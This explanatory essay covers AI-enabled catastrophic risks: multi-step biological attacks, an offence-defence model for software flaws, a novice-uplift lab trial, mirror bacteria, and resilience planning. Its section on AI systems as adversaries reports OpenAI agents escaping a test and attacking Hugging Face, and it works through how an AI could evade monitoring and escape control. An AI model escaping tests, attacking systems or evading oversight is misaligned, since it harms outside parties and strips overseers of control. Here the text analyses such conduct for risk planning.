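Optimists reply that a serious attack takes many steps, and defenders can stop it by blocking any one of them. A group planning a biological attack, for example, needs materials and skill as well as information, and must avoid the police throughout. If an attack has five independent steps and the group has a 50% chance of completing each, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If AI raises the chance to 90% for two of the steps, the attack succeeds about 10% of the time. The risk has more than tripled, but most attacks still fail at one or more of the other three steps.

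This protection weakens if the group can keep trying. With three attempts at each of the five original steps, the group has an 87.5% chance of completing each one and a 51% chance of completing them all. Barriers are therefore much more useful if attackers face consequences for failing. If a DNA supplier refuses a suspicious order and tells no one, the buyer can try another supplier, but a report to the police could end the plot.

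Toner thinks defenders with the newest AI models can handle attackers with older ones to some extent in some cases, though some people argue they will always be able to. This works less well when the defence has to be manufactured or tested in a clinical trial, since an attacker doesn't need a regulator's approval.

### When both sides spend more on software

Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the offence-defence balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending, can change as both sides spend more, even if the technology stays the same. In their model of software, an attacker and a defender each search for flaws at random, and the attacker can use any flaw that the defender has missed. If a program has 100 flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, the average number the attacker can use is:

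**A × (100 − D) ÷ 100**

The middle column of the table shows the results when attackers and defenders find the same number of flaws. The last column accounts for unfixed flaws, which the model leaves out. It assumes that maintainers fix only 12% of the flaws defenders find, the share they had fixed of those Anthropic reported.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable by the attacker, if defenders fix all they find | Usable by the attacker, if defenders fix 12% |
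|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 47 |
| 90 | 9 | 80 |
| 100 | 0 | 88 |

Better searching helps the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Past the halfway point, the defender has found so many flaws that few are left for the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. In the last column, the attacker's advantage keeps growing, so AI tools that only find flaws could make old, rarely patched systems less safe.

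The model also assumes that programmers add no new flaws, which favours the defender. But it assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both use similar AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which would help the defender. Five of the six planned Firefox attacks were withdrawn after Mozilla fixed one flaw, which suggests that this overlap can be large.

### The same test for pathogens

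Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens for later work, but their conditions for offensive-then-defensive scaling can be used to examine them. Full protection at any one point must stop an attack there, the defender must eventually be able to protect every point, and total harm must be close to zero when every point is protected. Until every point is protected, the attacker can exploit gaps.

Defenders probably can't protect against every possible pathogen, because an attacker could alter a known disease or choose one without a vaccine. Diseases spread by only a few routes, such as air, water and food, so protecting those may be more feasible. A $30 reusable respirator for each of about 340 million Americans would cost roughly $10 billion, which a rich country could afford. People would still have to wear them, and many would not do so at home.

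Gaps in protection are more dangerous when a disease is contagious, because one infected town can infect the next, but an outbreak can shrink without perfect coverage. The larger difference from defending software is timing, because factories need months to make respirators or vaccines. More spending could eventually favour defenders against pathogens, if most of it comes before the outbreak.

### A trial with 153 novices

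The best direct evidence on whether AI helps beginners with dangerous laboratory work comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks resembling steps in producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use the leading AI models with their safety filters switched off.

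Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), but people with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

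So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

The trial may overstate how close novices are to making a weapon, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one project. It may also understate what AI can do now, since the models tested are more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.

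AI helps novices more with computer work than with laboratory work. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, cite a study of eight sets of computer-based tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also cite an analysis concluding that the barrier of hands-on skill is overstated. They say no published study has yet shown AI designing, from start to finish, a new human pathogen that worked in a laboratory.

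Novices may also be the wrong people to study when a single success would be catastrophic. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices because they can ask better questions and spot mistakes. An organised group can pool its members' skills, and an insider can bypass laboratory checks. Planners would learn more about such groups from a trial with a few dozen trained biologists, though the organisers would need strict rules on the tasks and who sees the results.

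Reflection's later *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adds little evidence. It describes a small trial in which novices planned a biological attack on paper, using either the company's Beam model or Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. But the trial included no laboratory work, its results were not statistically significant, and one participant's score was an outlier. Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 can show whether Beam adds to an existing risk, but not how large that risk already is. If ten successive models each help attackers 10% more than the one before, each increase looks minor, but the final model helps about 2.6 times as much as the original.

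Specialised biological tools may be harder to contain than general models. Chan and colleagues report that 61.5% of the potentially dangerous tools in one analysis were already fully open-source, so defenders against their misuse have no adaptation buffer left.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms, so immune systems, which often recognise invaders by shape, might not recognise it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating one. Two of them write in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards this technology. They think someone could build a mirror bacterium within 10 to 30 years.

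The scientists fear that mirror bacteria would evade many immune defences in people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and predators that normally keep bacteria in check. According to Boing Boing's *Here's a great new thing to worry about* (2024), which quotes the paper, even a species that infects only some hosts could cause "unprecedented and irreversible harm". Respirators and filtered air might protect some people for a while, but they can't protect farmland and forests.

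Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so nobody has observed how one behaves. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that it would find fewer usable nutrients. British scientific advisers have also said that its mirror structure might make it harder for it to infect ordinary cells, according to the Russian-language news site KZ24. These doubts lower the estimated risk, but testing them by building the organism would create the danger scientists want to avoid.

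Preventing mirror life looks unusually practical. Creating it would require major scientific advances and large investments, so a ban can start before anyone has the capability. A ban would also block little useful research, because researchers could still make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines. KZ24 reports that in July 2026 RAND proposed a strategy to stop anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life. Governments could refuse to fund the work and check orders for unusual ingredients. AI could shorten the estimated 10 to 30 years needed to create mirror life, which is a reason to agree on rules soon.

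### AI systems as adversaries

The attackers discussed so far have been people using AI tools, but an AI system can also act against the people who run it, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. Thousands of copies of a much more capable system could act at once, faster than people can respond, and people might not be able to regain control.

Toner excludes this danger from her argument for adaptation buffers. She writes that societies have long dealt with technologies that give harmful people more powerful tools, but have no experience with machines smarter than people. She is "much less sanguine" that adaptation would help with such machines.

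In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a system far more intelligent than people, built with anything like current methods, would defeat humanity, so governments should agree to stop development. On this view, hardening particular systems has limited value because a smarter adversary would find a weakness that the defenders had not imagined. Similarly, people who lose to a much stronger chess program often can't say in advance which move will beat them. A real conflict differs from chess, however, because the defenders can start with far more resources and can prevent the other side from acting.

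Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary security measures to remain useful. They distinguish an AI system's ability from its power to affect the world. A company can limit that power by giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring what it does and installing switches that stop it automatically. AI control researchers study how to keep these limits working even if a model tries to get around them, for example by having a weaker but more trusted model check its work.

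The disagreement depends largely on how quickly monitoring gets worse as AI systems improve. If a system needs ten forbidden actions to escape and its operators have a 20% chance of noticing each one, it escapes unnoticed about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If a more capable system needs only four and operators have a 5% chance of noticing each one, it escapes unnoticed about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). The Hugging Face attack offers some support to both sides. Investigators traced it to OpenAI's agents, which suggests that current systems leave evidence, but this took nine days.

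Nobody can yet test defences against a system far more capable than people. A company can test them against its current models, and against skilled people who have the same access as a model and act as a hostile AI would. If these testers keep escaping, the company has good reason not to deploy the model, but if they never escape, it learns little about a system better at the task than any of them.

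### What resilience still adds

Resilience can still help with threats that it can't defeat, though how much it helps varies a great deal.

| Threat | What resilience adds | Is prevention essential? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-built attacks on software | Usually full recovery | Mainly for equipment that would take years to replace |
| Engineered contagious disease | Slower spread; protected hospitals, food and water | Yes, for diseases that could spread worldwide |
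| Mirror bacteria | Shelter for some people, perhaps temporarily | Yes |
| Hostile AI that people can still monitor | Detection, containment and working services | For access to the most dangerous systems |
| Hostile AI far beyond human ability | Possibly some warning and delay | Yes, if such a system could escape control |

The measures in the table's second column are worth funding even for the worst threats. In 1918 a ship brought influenza to Western Samoa, where about a fifth of the population died. The governor of neighbouring American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine, and nobody there is known to have died of the disease that year. Islands and remote regions could prepare for a similar quarantine by storing food, medicine and spare parts, since it would also cut off their imports. Unless the threat reached these refuges too, more people would survive with working farms and power,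 and recovery would be faster.

Delaying a threat is useful if people can use the extra time to respond. Slowing a pathogen's spread for a month lets scientists start making a vaccine. A warning that an AI system is evading its controls lets a company shut it down, but only if people can run the services that depend on it. Hospitals and power grids that can operate without AI therefore make prevention easier, because officials can order a shutdown without causing a second disaster.

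Resilience can also deter some attackers. A state has less reason to attack a power grid if it expects the target to recover within days. People who want destruction for its own sake are harder to deter. An AI system might respond to strong defences by waiting until it is more capable, so deterrence could delay an attack without preventing it. Developers would have to use the delay to fix the system or stop building stronger ones.

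Planners often won't know whether society could recover from a threat. Suppose an attack would cost 10 billion if society recovered, but has a 2% chance of causing 10 trillion in lasting damage. The expected cost is about 210 billion, of which 200 billion comes from the chance of lasting damage. Planners who budgeted only for the usual outcome would spend far too little on prevention. The 2% is a guess, so they should check whether their decision would change if it were 0.2%. The expected cost would then be about 30 billion, still three times the cost if society recovered.
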